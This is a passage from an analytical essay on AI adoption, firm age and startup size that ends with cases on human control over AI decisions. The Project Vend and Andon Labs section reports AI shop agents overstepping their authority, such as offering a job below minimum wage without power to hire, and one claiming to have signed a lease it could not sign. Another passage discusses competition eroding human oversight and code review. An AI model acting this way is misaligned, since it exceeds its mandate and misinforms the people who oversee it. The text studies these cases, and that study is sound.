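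Most giant firms are old, so measuring AI use by the share of firms gives a different result from measuring it by the share of workers. Suppose 99 of 100 old firms have ten workers each and don't use AI, while the other has 10,000 workers and does. Only 1% of the firms use AI, but that firm employs 91% of the workers. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues) found a similar pattern in American data. Young firms used AI more than old ones, but when firms were weighted by employment, use was highest among the youngest and the oldest.

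The imprinting argument depends on old firms being slower to adopt AI. Many small ones are, such as a family-run building firm that may never need it, but the large old firms that newcomers would have to displace seem to be among the most eager users.

### The productivity J-curve

Firms that adopt a major new technology often become less productive before they become more productive. Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve because the fall and the larger rise that follows look roughly like the letter J on a graph.

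Part of the fall can come from how statisticians measure output. Suppose a factory's 100 workers make 1,000 parts a day, and the factory then moves ten workers off the line to train a camera system that spots defects. Output drops to 900 parts, so productivity appears to have fallen by 10%, although the ten workers are building something the factory will use for years. But productivity really has fallen if all 100 workers stay on the line and make only 900 parts because the new system keeps stopping production.

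McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for the pattern in American manufacturing and concluded that the early losses were mostly real. When plants used more AI, they accumulated half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs. The researchers used a survey of about 28,500 plants in 2021 and a dataset that followed about 55,000 firms from 2012 to 2017 and tracked their growth until 2021. They measured AI use with an index, and each estimate below is for an increase of one standard deviation in that index.

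In the 2021 survey, plants that used more AI were 1.3% less productive than otherwise similar plants. Among the firms followed over time, those that took up more AI by 2017 lost about 2% of their productivity. From 2017 to 2021, such firms grew slightly faster than others, with an extra 0.8% growth in employment and 0.5% in sales. Firms that closed before 2021 are missing from the growth figures, so the recovery probably looks better than it was.

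The study also estimates a much larger productivity loss, 44%, using an instrumental variable: whether a plant's manager named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier to using AI. Plants whose managers did not name it used slightly more AI, by about 0.08 standard deviations, and their output per worker was about 6% lower. If AI caused that whole gap, a full standard deviation increase in AI use would have about twelve times the effect. The 44% estimate uses the same logic but also controls for each plant's equipment.

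Multiplying by twelve also multiplies any error. If some of the 6% gap arose because managers who see no lack of expertise tend to be overconfident, the estimate would include the effects of their other mistakes as well as those of AI. Workshops that make small custom orders provide a test, because the manager's answer did not predict AI use there. They showed no clear productivity gap, which is consistent with the method being sound, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gap of 6%. Even if the method is sound, the 44% applies only to the roughly 3% of plants whose use of AI depended on having this expertise. The losses of 1% to 2% are a better guide to what a typical adopter experienced.

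### Older firms lost more

These averages hide a large difference by age. The equation for the firms followed from 2012 to 2017 is

*change in log productivity = 0.0790 × AI − 0.0307 × AI × log of firm's age + other terms*

The second term makes the effect of AI worse for older firms. A similar equation covers sales growth from 2017 to 2021. The table shows the results of both equations for three firm ages.

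| Age of firm | Productivity, 2012–2017 | Sales growth, 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3.0% higher | 1.9 points faster |
| 25 years | 2.0% lower | 0.4 points faster |
| 50 years | 4.0% lower | 0.2 points slower |

The effect on productivity is a gain for firms younger than about 13 years and a loss for older ones, though the coefficients are too uncertain to treat that age as exact. A five-year-old firm seems to have had no dip in productivity, while a 50-year-old firm had a dip and had not clearly recovered by 2021.

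McElheran and colleagues also report that labour productivity grew about 2% more at younger firms that used more AI. That figure is the equation's prediction for a one-year-old firm, because the equation uses the logarithm of firm age, which is zero at age one. Every firm in the data already existed in 2012, so none was that young in 2017. For a five-year-old firm, the equation predicts 1.1%.

The age difference has two possible explanations. McElheran and colleagues expected older firms to lose more because they have more experience with the old methods, which AI makes less useful. If so, today's AI-native firms will have the same trouble with the next technology. The other explanation is imprinting: a firm founded in 1992 started with computers and habits that suit AI badly, and would have struggled with it at any age. The data can't separate the two explanations because the effects of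 age and founding year are generally hard to tell apart.

A 2% loss hurts a firm but rarely puts it out of business. If a firm adds $100 million of value a year and keeps $10 million of it as profit, losing 2% of the value added takes a fifth of the profit. A firm with several plants can spread the risk by converting them one at a time. McElheran and colleagues found that AI use elsewhere in a firm raised a plant's productivity by about 40%, but this estimate relies on the same kind of instrument as the estimate of the 44% loss, so I trust its direction more than its size.

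### Banks without branches

In the late 1990s, entrepreneurs in the United States opened banks that existed only online. Without branches to pay for, they expected to undercut other banks. In *The Performance of Internet-Based Business Models*, Robert DeYoung (2005) compared them with new banks that had branches and found that the internet-only banks made lower profits on average. Since both groups were new, the gap came from the business model rather than the banks' age. It narrowed as the internet-only banks grew, so some of them may have been too small for the model to be profitable.

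Established banks kept their branches and added websites. DeYoung, Lang and Nolle (2007), in *How the Internet Affects Output and Performance at Community Banks*, found that small American banks that let customers make transactions online became more profitable than those that relied on branches alone, mainly through fees on deposit accounts. Better-run banks may have been quicker to build websites, which would explain some of the difference. But the older banks didn't have to close their branches to benefit from the internet.

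Websites worked well as additions to old banks, but factories that attached an electric motor to an old shaft got only a small part of the benefit of electricity. AI could resemble either case. If Alder can add scoring software and still have an officer sign each loan, it can catch up with newer lenders and keep human review. If requiring the signature cancels most of the gain, Alder has to choose between catching up and keeping human review.

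Whether a loan officer's review is worthwhile probably depends on the size of the loan. If an officer costs $60 an hour and spends ten minutes on each file, a review costs $10. That is half the profit on a $500 loan that earns $20. On a $200,000 loan that earns $4,000, it is a quarter of one per cent, and avoiding a single mistake would pay for thousands of reviews. Both legacy and digital-native lenders therefore have reason to stop reviewing the small loans and keep reviewing the large ones.

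### Who made the decisions

Electrification changed where machines stood and how work moved between them, but people still decided what to make and when to stop. If anything, workers had more control over a machine with its own motor, because it could run independently of the rest of the factory. Online banking let customers move money without a clerk, and a bank could offer it without changing who approved mortgages.

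Some digital firms left decisions to software from the start. A search engine ranks pages without anyone checking each result, while an old newspaper could go online and still have editors choose its front page. No team of editors could have ranked the results of millions of searches a day, so this difference may not be due to imprinting, even though it looks like it. Most of the decisions left to the search engine were ones nobody had made before, so the older technologies are a poor guide to whether firms will withdraw people from decisions they already make.

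Dropping human review is also easier than electrifying a mill. A mill owner needed a new building, whereas Alder could abolish its second signature by changing a software setting. Durable equipment slowed electrification, but it would do little to keep human review in place. If review survives at older firms, it will be because staff, customers or regulators want it, or because it still catches enough mistakes.

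Surveys of AI use can't settle the matter because they seldom record whether a person or the software makes the final decision. The 2021 factory survey defined AI as a system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for an objective that humans determine. A plant where a manager reads the software's advice and a plant where the software acts alone would both count as users. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 66% of American firms using AI rely on it only to augment tasks. That figure doesn't show how much control people keep. A lender could truthfully say that software augments its officers' work even if each officer approves 600 loans a day, too many to review carefully.

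The 2021 factory survey asked about structured management practices, such as setting production targets and regularly reviewing performance figures. McElheran and colleagues found that using more AI led managers in plants more than 25 years old to abandon some of these practices. They calculate that this explains roughly half of the productivity those plants lost, based on comparing a loss of 32% with one of 68%. But successive percentage losses compound, so the share is nearer a third on a logarithmic scale.

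Two of the practices covered whether ordinary workers took part in reviewing performance figures and how many of them knew the production targets. The estimates suggest that AI use slightly reduced both in old plants and increased both in younger ones. These estimates depend on the same fragile instrument as the 44% loss, but they run counter to the imprinting account, in which older firms keep people involved and younger firms do without them. However, workers who review performance figures don't necessarily have the authority to stop a machine, and the study didn't measure who did.

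## Workforce data on AI-native startups

A survey that records whether a firm uses AI doesn't show whether its founders built it around AI. Several research teams have tried to identify firms that were built this way and count their workers.

*AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compares AI-native startups with other startups in the same industry and cohort, using two samples. The first contains nearly 2,900 startups that went through Y Combinator, a Californian programme that invests in batches of very young companies, between 2020 and 2024. The second contains tens of thousands of venture-backed American startups in the PitchBook database that closed their first financing in the same years. Kim and Koning linked both samples to workforce records from Revelio Labs, which compiles online career profiles.

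### Competing definitions

Kim and Koning use "AI-native" to mean firms built around AI capabilities. *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*, an account of their study in the trade magazine HRD, calls the firms in the comparison "AI-tagged". Some of these firms may not fit the definition, because a tag is easy to acquire and founders looking for investors in 2024 had good reason to want one.

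Other definitions depend on what the firm sells. The World Economic Forum article *How AI is fundamentally changing the operational needs of startups* (2025) requires a core product built on AI from the ground up. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) counts a startup as AI-native if its product or service depends on generative AI, and as "AI-enabled" if it uses generative AI in its own work. A firm can be both. A delivery company that writes its adverts with a chatbot is AI-enabled, while a company that sells a chatbot for taking orders is AI-native, even if its own staff never use one.

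*From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) uses the term "AI-native" more strictly, only for ventures that specialise in developing AI from the start and build their core technology themselves. Few of the startups that Bena and colleagues call AI-native clearly meet that standard. About 44% depend heavily on other companies' models, and another 51% depend on them to a meaningful degree. Only 1.3% build core models, infrastructure or data layers.

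If researchers classify firms by their current websites, a company that opened in 2020 and switched to an AI product in 2023 counts as AI-native, even though it converted later. None of these definitions depends on whether people review the firm's decisions.

### Fewer people and fewer managers

The table gives Kim and Koning's main results. Each compares AI-native firms with other startups of the same industry and cohort.

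| | AI-native firms |
|---|---|
| Employees, Y Combinator sample | 25% fewer |
| Employees, PitchBook sample | 12% fewer |
| Engineers as a share of staff | 13% greater |
| Managers as a share of staff | about 15% lower |
| Entry-level workers as a share of staff | about 15% lower |
| Hierarchy | half a seniority level flatter |
| Valuation | comparable |

The percentages for workforce shares are relative differences. In a blog summary of the paper, Buteau gives the difference in engineers' share of staff as five percentage points, which implies a rise from roughly 38% to 43%. For entry-level workers, the difference is about four points in the Y Combinator sample and six in the PitchBook sample, according to Financial Express' *A brutal 11% plunge*.

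The unadjusted gap in headcount is far larger. HRD reports that the average AI startup in the Y Combinator sample had about 13 workers and the average non-AI startup 42. Much of that difference could come from when the firms started. Suppose the 2020 batch has 20 AI firms with 36 people each and 80 others with 48, while the 2024 batch has 80 AI firms with six people each and 20 others with eight. AI firms are 25% smaller in both batches. But when the batches are combined, AI firms average 12 people and the others average 40, because most of the AI firms have had less time to hire.

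The result for managers is harder to interpret, since small firms need fewer managers whoever founded them. If a typical startup had 40 people and six managers, an AI-native firm that was 25% smaller, with a 15% lower share of managers, would have 30 people and about four managers. The numbers would be the same if every startup, AI-native or not, appointed one manager for every five people beyond the first ten. Comparing firms with the same number of staff would separate a founder's dislike of hierarchy from this effect of size, but comparing firms within an industry and cohort can't.

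Kim and Koning infer from comparable valuations and fewer employees that each employee creates more value. But a valuation reflects what investors expect a firm to earn, and many investors in these years were keen to own AI companies. In the PitchBook sample, valuation per employee was 76% higher at AI-tagged firms. Having 12% fewer employees would raise it by only about 14%, so most of the difference must come from something else, such as higher valuations or an unusual set of firms with published valuations.

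AI-native startups seem able to afford more staff, since they raised about 20% more capital per employee than other startups (Fortune, 2026). Staying small is better evidence of a deliberate choice when a founder has the money to hire.

### AI in the work and AI in the product

Kim and Koning describe two ways in which AI could make a firm smaller. In the process channel, employees use AI to do their existing jobs faster, such as a tutor who prepares lessons with ChatGPT. In the product channel, AI is part of what the firm sells, such as software that does the tutoring.

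The researchers found support mainly for the product channel. AI-native firms named AI coding tools such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot in their job postings at about 2.6 times the rate of other firms, but naming these tools didn't predict a smaller staff once the researchers controlled for other differences. Firms that built AI into their products had about ten fewer employees than comparable firms. At FazeShift, one of the paper's examples, ten people run an automated service that handles invoicing and collections for other companies.

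The evidence against the process channel is weaker than the evidence for the product channel because job postings are a poor record of which tools people use at work, and such errors usually push an estimate towards zero. Also, a firm that uses AI well enough to avoid hiring will post few jobs.

The gap was largest in services such as tutoring and mental health, where AI-native firms had about 30% of the headcount of other startups. But a company with 100 human tutors and a company with a software tutor are very different businesses, even if a database puts them in the same industry. Their founders might still hire, pay and supervise employees in the same way, in which case the firms would share an employment blueprint despite their different products.

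New firms can also change an industry through the products they sell to older firms, not only by displacing them. According to Financial Express, 43% of the AI-native startups were building products that fully automate work people used to do. Many of their customers will presumably be older firms. If Alder Credit bought its scoring software from a startup with ten employees and dropped its second signature, the change would be conversion, even though an AI-native firm that makes no loans had caused it.

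### New startups after ChatGPT

Kim and Koning caution that their results are correlational. Founders who prefer small teams may also be more likely to use AI. Bena and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing whole industries, regardless of whether a particular founder used AI.

They measured each industry's exposure to generative AI from the tasks that people brought to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in December 2024, weighted by how common those tasks are in the industry's jobs. They compared the change after late 2022 in industries with above-median exposure to the change in industries below the median. As in the Norwegian study of founder deaths, comparing changes removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as higher interest rates. It doesn't remove the effect of shocks that hit the more exposed industries harder, and many of those industries are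 in technology.

After ChatGPT's release, startup formation rose about 20% more in industries exposed to AI. The study measured startup size by linking companies in Crunchbase to their employees' LinkedIn profiles. The average startup had 4.6 employees at the end of its founding year, and exposure reduced that by nearly 25%, or slightly more than one person. Exposed startups also covered fewer occupations. Across startups, software developers rose from 6.6% to 11.3% of employees, while the shares of marketing managers and general operations managers fell. These shifts broadly agree with Kim and Koning's account.

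Total employment at firms up to a year old nevertheless rose by 7.4% in exposed industries. Bena and colleagues explain that the increase in the number of new firms more than offset their smaller size. However, 20% more firms with 25% fewer employees each would reduce total employment by 10% (1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9). For employment to rise by 7.4%, the average new firm could only be about 10% smaller. The figures probably conflict because they come from three different datasets. The employment figure covers new firms of every kind, while the 25% comes from a sample dominated by technology companies. Across all new firms, the reduction in size may be much less than 25%.

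The researchers also classified individual startups. Those they called AI-native averaged 4.69 employees at the end of their first year if they opened before 2022 and 3.87 if they opened after, a fall of about 17%, while the average for other startups hardly changed. The average for AI-enabled startups fell more, from 7.56 to 5.35, but even the later group was larger than startups with no visible AI use, which had four or five employees. This may be partly because the researchers called a firm AI-enabled only if they found public evidence, such as a company blog or a job advert, and larger firms produce more of both.

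### Did older startups adapt less?

In *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) followed 94,789 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and averaging about 11 employees. They used each firm's jobs just before the release to calculate the share of its work that generative AI could affect. Within two quarters of the release, startups with a larger share of such work had begun to cut staff, mostly junior people and those who carried out plans rather than made them.

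Bena and colleagues cite this result as a 3% contraction and contrast it with their own 25%. But the main estimate from Gupta and colleagues is an 8% fall at a startup whose work is entirely exposed. The average startup's work was 31% exposed, which gives a fall of about 2.5% and may be where the 3% comes from.

Imprinting predicts a large effect on new firms and a small one on existing firms. Founders who started in 2023 could take AI into account before hiring anyone, while those who started in 2020 had already built teams to work without it. Because the existing firms were only a few years old, they had started with much the same laws, investors and office software as the new ones. The comparison is therefore close to the ideal one, between firms founded just before and just after a technology arrived.

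The contrast is even larger when the two studies are put on the same scale. Bena and colleagues compared startups above and below the median exposure. In Gupta and colleagues' data, the standard deviation of exposure was ten percentage points, so if exposure follows a bell curve, the average firm above the median was about 16 points more exposed than the average firm below it. That implies an employment difference of only 1.3% (0.16 × 8%), compared with 25% for new firms.

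Much of the contrast could still be unrelated to imprinting, because AI may have led people to create very small firms that would otherwise not have existed. If 100 startups a year open with an average of 4.6 employees, and AI prompts another 20 people to open startups where they work alone, the average falls to 4.0, even though none of the original 100 has hired fewer people. That 13% drop could account for about half of the 25%. Bena and colleagues' data are consistent with this explanation, since all of the extra entry came from firms below the median size for their industry, and one-person startups became more common in exposed categories.

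Existing firms also face obstacles to change that new ones avoid. A startup that would hire nine people if it were starting today might keep its current 11, because dismissals are unpleasant and it expects to need all 11 next year. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), which models how firms combine people and AI, likewise suggests that new firms will be smaller while existing ones mostly change the kinds of workers they employ. Its model does not assume that founders' ideas persist, and that assumption is also unnecessary to explain why the owners of old mills delayed electrification.

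The two studies also measured exposure differently and looked at firms at different ages. One counted staff at the end of a firm's first year, and the other followed firms through 2025. However, Gupta and colleagues compared whole markets (an industry within a state), combining new and existing startups. In more exposed markets, the number of startups rose by 6% and their average size fell by 4%. Both new and existing firms became smaller, but the combined average doesn't separate their contributions.

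Among the existing startups, founders with coding experience or a computer science background made the largest cuts, while serial founders and firms backed by venture capital showed no clear difference. A firm may therefore convert more easily if its founder understands the new technology, even if she started the firm without it.

### Other counts of startup staff

Estimates from other data range from a very small difference to a very large one. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) found in Chinese company registrations that, after ChatGPT's release, new firms in areas with more AI activity had 0.8% fewer executives. The average new firm had about two executives, so this is roughly one fewer per 60 firms. But a firm can hire fewer employees without having fewer executives.

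*Leaner Startups, More Founders*, from the payroll company Gusto, compares US startups at 12 months old. In industries Gusto classes as AI-enabled, firms founded in 2024 had about 6% fewer employees than similar firms founded in 2023. LinkedIn's figures, published in Mint's *These tiny startups are getting even smaller with help from AI*, cover a longer period. Among startups with at least five employees in their first year, those founded in 2022 averaged 20.7 employees by their third year, 36% fewer than the 32.5 averaged by those founded in 2018.

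The LinkedIn comparison shows some growth after founding, but it doesn't separate AI-native firms from others. The 2018 startups also reached their third year around 2021, when money was easy to raise and startup headcount peaked. Headcount began to fall before ChatGPT was widely known.

### Small by design

SPEC asked founders how they planned to keep, choose and control employees. Some founders now seem to ask first whether to have employees at all. A founder's assumption that AI should do a job unless there is a good reason to hire a person could itself work as an employment blueprint.

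Jay Reno's furniture rental business, which he started in 2017, had about 150 staff at its peak. His current company, Pointhound, helps people book flights with credit-card points and has four full-time employees. In Mint's *These AI-native companies have tiny staffs and fewer bosses*, Reno says he might need two more people if sales grew tenfold overnight. That estimate is untested, and some of the difference in staffing between the two companies may be because furniture rental requires people to move the furniture.

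OffDeal, an AI-driven investment bank, started without junior bankers. Diario de Cuyo's *El puesto clave de las empresas que está desapareciendo* quotes OffDeal's chief executive as saying that if the firm had hired junior bankers from the first day, it would not have had to find new ways of working. Engineers followed the bankers for two weeks, listed what they did, and automated tasks such as preparing for client calls. If those systems are now designed for a firm without junior bankers, adding some later could be awkward. Complementary practices make a founding choice last in this way.

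In other firms the small team came later. Mint reports that Butternut AI, which makes a website builder, went from nine people to four after its founders dismissed five engineers, and that AgentCollect, which collects unpaid invoices, went from 50 to about 30. A researcher who counted staff in 2026 would find small AI firms in all four cases, though only Pointhound and OffDeal illustrate a founding plan. (Founders who talk to reporters about their tiny teams are also unlikely to be typical.)

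Kim and Koning's field experiment, *Mapping AI into Production*, gives firmer evidence that young firms can change how they use AI. Some of the 515 high-growth startups in the experiment received information about how other firms had reorganized production around AI. Those startups found 44% more uses for AI, many of them in product development. The experiment addresses a problem explained in *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard: individual employees can work faster with AI while the company's overall performance barely improves.

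Only some startups received the information, so the increase can be attributed to it much more confidently than the differences in headcount can be attributed to AI. The increase also means that a startup's use of AI was not fixed at founding. Whether that counts against imprinting depends on how long the sensitive period lasts, and it may well still be open for a firm with five employees and no finished product.

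### Will they add managers as they grow?

The studies show that AI-native startups differ from other startups in their first few years, but not whether the difference lasts, since a firm from Y Combinator's last batch of 2024 is only about two years old.

SPEC gives a reason to doubt that AI-native startups will keep having few managers. A founder who wants experienced engineers and few managers closely resembles the founders with the engineering blueprint, and 12 of those 49 firms had become bureaucracies by the time of the CEO interview. There is a little evidence that AI companies do stay flat. Snyder reports in *AI JD = Actually, It's Just Developers*, a newsletter about hiring at AI companies, that the later-stage ones are flatter, with 8.9 employees per manager. But these firms may have been unusual from the beginning, and data from a single point in time can't show whether they used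 to have even fewer managers.

A proper follow-up would track every firm in several batches, including those that later failed or were sold. Researchers would record in the first year whether each firm was AI-native, how many people its founder wanted to employ, and who could approve or stop its decisions. They would then count employees and managers every year and compare firms at the same size as well as at the same age.

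Comparing AI-native firms with other startups at the same headcount shows whether their flatter structure lasts. Suppose that at 30 employees, AI-native firms have three managers and other startups have four. If AI-native firms have 30 managers at 200 employees and the others have 40, the difference has lasted, but if both have 40, it was temporary. Comparing firms at the same age would not distinguish these outcomes, because in either case a five-year-old AI-native firm with 50 employees would have fewer managers than another five-year-old startup with 200.

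Even a difference that lasted ten years might not be an imprint. If AI stays cheap and keeps improving, a firm could remain small because that continues to pay. The most informative firms would therefore be those for which hiring became the better choice. Nearly all the AI-native startups that Bena and colleagues classified rely on outside models, so a sharp rise in the price of those models would provide a test. Firms that still avoided hiring people once it was cheaper would look imprinted rather than responsive to costs.

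The 515 startups in the field experiment could provide another test. The startups that did not receive the information will probably learn most of it within a few years, from competitors or from their own mistakes. If the startups that received it still have fewer employees or managers once both groups know the same things, the most likely reason would be that they learned it earlier.

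## Case reports, experiments and law on human control in firms

Researchers have to look at particular firms, at experiments in which AI ran a business, and at records of how people review AI's work to learn who can approve, alter or stop a decision, because counts of employees and managers don't include that information.

### Why competition might remove people from decisions

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and governments without any AI system seizing power. They expect that AI will eventually make better and faster decisions than people about investment, supply chains and the use of resources. A company that insisted on strict human oversight would then be at a disadvantage to companies that handed over control, and might not survive.

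Suppose Alder's software wrongly approves one loan in 500, each mistake costs $10,000, and an officer who reads the file catches half of the mistakes. Reading a file then saves $10 on average, the same as the cost of the ten minutes it takes the officer. If better software makes only one mistake in 5,000 loans and the officer still catches half, reading a file saves $1 but still costs $10. A rival that stops reading files can then charge $9 less per loan.

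Kulveit and colleagues describe other pressures in the same direction. A firm can copy software far more easily than it can train a person, so investors may favour firms that grow by adding software. Employers must also follow wage and safety rules and pay taxes on labour, while using AI carries few equivalent costs. And if firms expect to automate a job, they have less reason to train people for it, so Alder might later want reviewers and find none.

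On this account, older firms can keep more human control only for a while, because they will either convert or lose their customers, whatever their founders believed. Imprinting would affect which of the two happens, but human control would decline either way.

The argument is a forecast, based more on reasoning about incentives than on data from firms that kept or dropped oversight. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. In the example, a rival would gain nothing by dropping the review if the software kept making one mistake in 500.

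### Why the cost of errors might keep them there

The calculation for Alder treats mistakes as separate events, but one software fault can cause thousands of wrong decisions. Suppose a large online lender makes 10,000 loans a day, and a faulty update causes it to approve 200 that it should have refused. At $5,000 per bad loan, the fault costs $1 million a day, or $30 million if nobody notices until borrowers miss their first payments a month later.

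Officers who can recognise these loans and read 50 random files a day have a 64% chance of finding one on the first day and a 95% chance by the end of the third. At $10 a file, this check costs five cents per loan made. A rival that skipped it would save almost nothing and risk a ruinous loss, so competition should not push firms to drop it.

Others may also want a person in charge. An insurer covering the lender's losses could charge less if a named person can halt the software. A lender that might have to defend a decision in court might want an officer who can explain it. Some customers will pay more to deal with a person.

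These pressures do more to protect people's power to stop a system than to preserve human approval of each decision. The lender could satisfy its insurer with three officers and an off switch while issuing 9,950 loans a day that no officer had read. A single firm could therefore show the predicted effects of both competition and the cost of errors.

IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) reports that several companies, including Ford, are rehiring workers after AI systems failed to deliver the expected results. But a news story about firms that rehired doesn't show how many others cut staff and never regretted it.

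### Shops run by AI

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude, nicknamed Claudius, managed the stock and set the prices. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes below cost.

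In a second phase, the organizers used newer models and gave Claudius better tools for tracking costs and researching suppliers. They deliberately gave it no means of payment, so it had to check with a person before every purchase. They also added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic notes that Seymour shared many of Claudius's weaknesses because both ran on the same underlying model.

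Written procedures helped more. The organizers made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and weekly losses became rare as the phase went on. People still had to step in. The two agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the January price of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered someone a security guard job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Another employee then pointed out that it had no authority to hire.

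In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna chose the stock and interviewed and hired the staff. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, told Fortune (2026) that the aim was to have no human "decision-makers". But Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay, and its staff helped with permits. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna also claimed to have signed the lease, which legally required a human notary.

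In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*, which draws on logs seen by TIME, reports that Luna first recommended a formal warning, after someone at Andon Labs prompted it. It recommended dismissal only when the same person asked whether the worker was "really the right fit", a question that Petersson admitted was leading. According to Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, people at the lab then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, and Petersson said they would have intervened if it had been illegal or unethical.

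People at Andon Labs raised the question, steered the AI's answer and could have blocked it, although the AI formally made the decision. At a lender where officers sign 600 loans a day, people formally make the decisions, but software determines almost all of them. Survey researchers who asked only who makes the decisions would misdescribe both firms.

The shop's bank balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months, which TIME attributed partly to Luna's lenient management. However, if the rent came out of that account, it made up $37,500 of the $38,814 fall.

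Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, where the AI manager's first model spent about $38,000 against revenue of $9,000, according to ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*. It ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove and missed the bakery's order deadlines, so the staff bought pastries at a supermarket. The baristas could work around a bad decision, but only the owners could replace the manager. Andon Labs then switched to a different model, which ordered less.

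Andon Labs started in late 2023 and hopes to automate every part of an organization. It is about as AI-native as a firm can be, yet it kept people who could overrule the AI. It is a poor guide to ordinary startups because it runs the shops to learn where AI fails, monitors every interaction, and can accept losses that would close a normal café. But the trials do show how quickly controls can change. Within months, the organizers of Project Vend added new procedures, and a year later Andon Labs gave Luna spending power that Claudius never had.

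### Klarna's partial reversal

Klarna, a Swedish payments company founded in 2005, introduced an AI assistant for customer service in early 2024. OpenAI, which supplied the technology, reported that the assistant handled two thirds of Klarna's customer chats in its first month and did the work of 700 full-time agents.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given too much weight to cost and that this had lowered quality (Fortune, 2025). PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reported that Klarna began recruiting people so that customers could always speak to a person.

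Headlines about a reversal exaggerate the change. CX Dive reported that the chatbot was still handling two thirds of inquiries when the recruiting began, and that by November 2025 Siemiatkowski was claiming it did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, describes the chatbot taking most basic questions while a growing number of gig workers take the complex ones.

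Klarna is a legacy firm that moved most of a large operation to software almost at once, which counts against the claim that older firms keep people involved. However, it outsourced much of its customer service, so many of the people affected had never worked for it directly. Klarna could replace them without breaking the kind of unwritten understanding with its own staff that seemed to matter in SPEC. A co-founder also still runs Klarna, which may have made the change easier, since start-ups in the American study of founder deaths changed less after losing a founder.

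The return of human agents is evidence that customers can pressure a firm into reversing a change. It is weaker evidence of human control, because reaching a person helps only if that person can change the outcome. A gig worker who can apologise for a refused refund but cannot grant it has no control over the decision.

### A company that doubled its output of code

The best data on what happens to review come from a software company whose main product dates from 2012. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague usually reviews before they take effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 of these requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

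The company reached its target after ten months. By then, AI was writing about 90% of the changes, and the number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. The share of changes that a person other than the author reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The table converts the study's percentages into numbers, starting from 100 changes in early 2025.

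| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by another person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by software | 19 | 260 |
| Not reviewed by another person | 11 | 99 |

People were reviewing more than twice as many changes as before, but the number of changes that no second person had looked at rose ninefold. Much of the extra review was also superficial. A typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

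Late in the study, the firm began letting software approve some changes without waiting for a person, much as Alder dropped its second signature on some loans. Whoever wrote a change could still read it before submitting it, so a person may still have controlled changes that no one else reviewed.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Engineers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and fixes did not clearly follow AI-written changes more often than new features did. Perhaps many of the lost reviews had caught little, in which case the company gave up a practice that was no longer worthwhile. But these measures would miss faults that take years to appear and the loss of engineers who understand the code.

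Within the company, developers who started using AI proposed about 44% more changes in code collections created since 2022, but only about 12% more in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance. Both had the same managers and tools, so a difference in founders' beliefs can't explain the gap. Older code may be harder for AI to work with.

This company shows that a firm can change how it controls work within a year while keeping its founding product. But one company can't show what legacy firms usually do, and this one was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending on the tools.

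### Review at other organizations

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, the same as before AI agents were available. The review rate for changes with signs of AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor.

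A few very productive people can cause such a gap. Suppose nine programmers each submit ten AI-written changes and colleagues review 80% of them, while a tenth submits 110 and colleagues review 30%. Colleagues then review only 52.5% of all the changes, but the average rate per programmer is 75%. For the contributors labelled "fleet operators" in the study, the share of changes that colleagues reviewed fell below 30%. That share was only about half even in early 2024, so AI cannot explain all of the difference.

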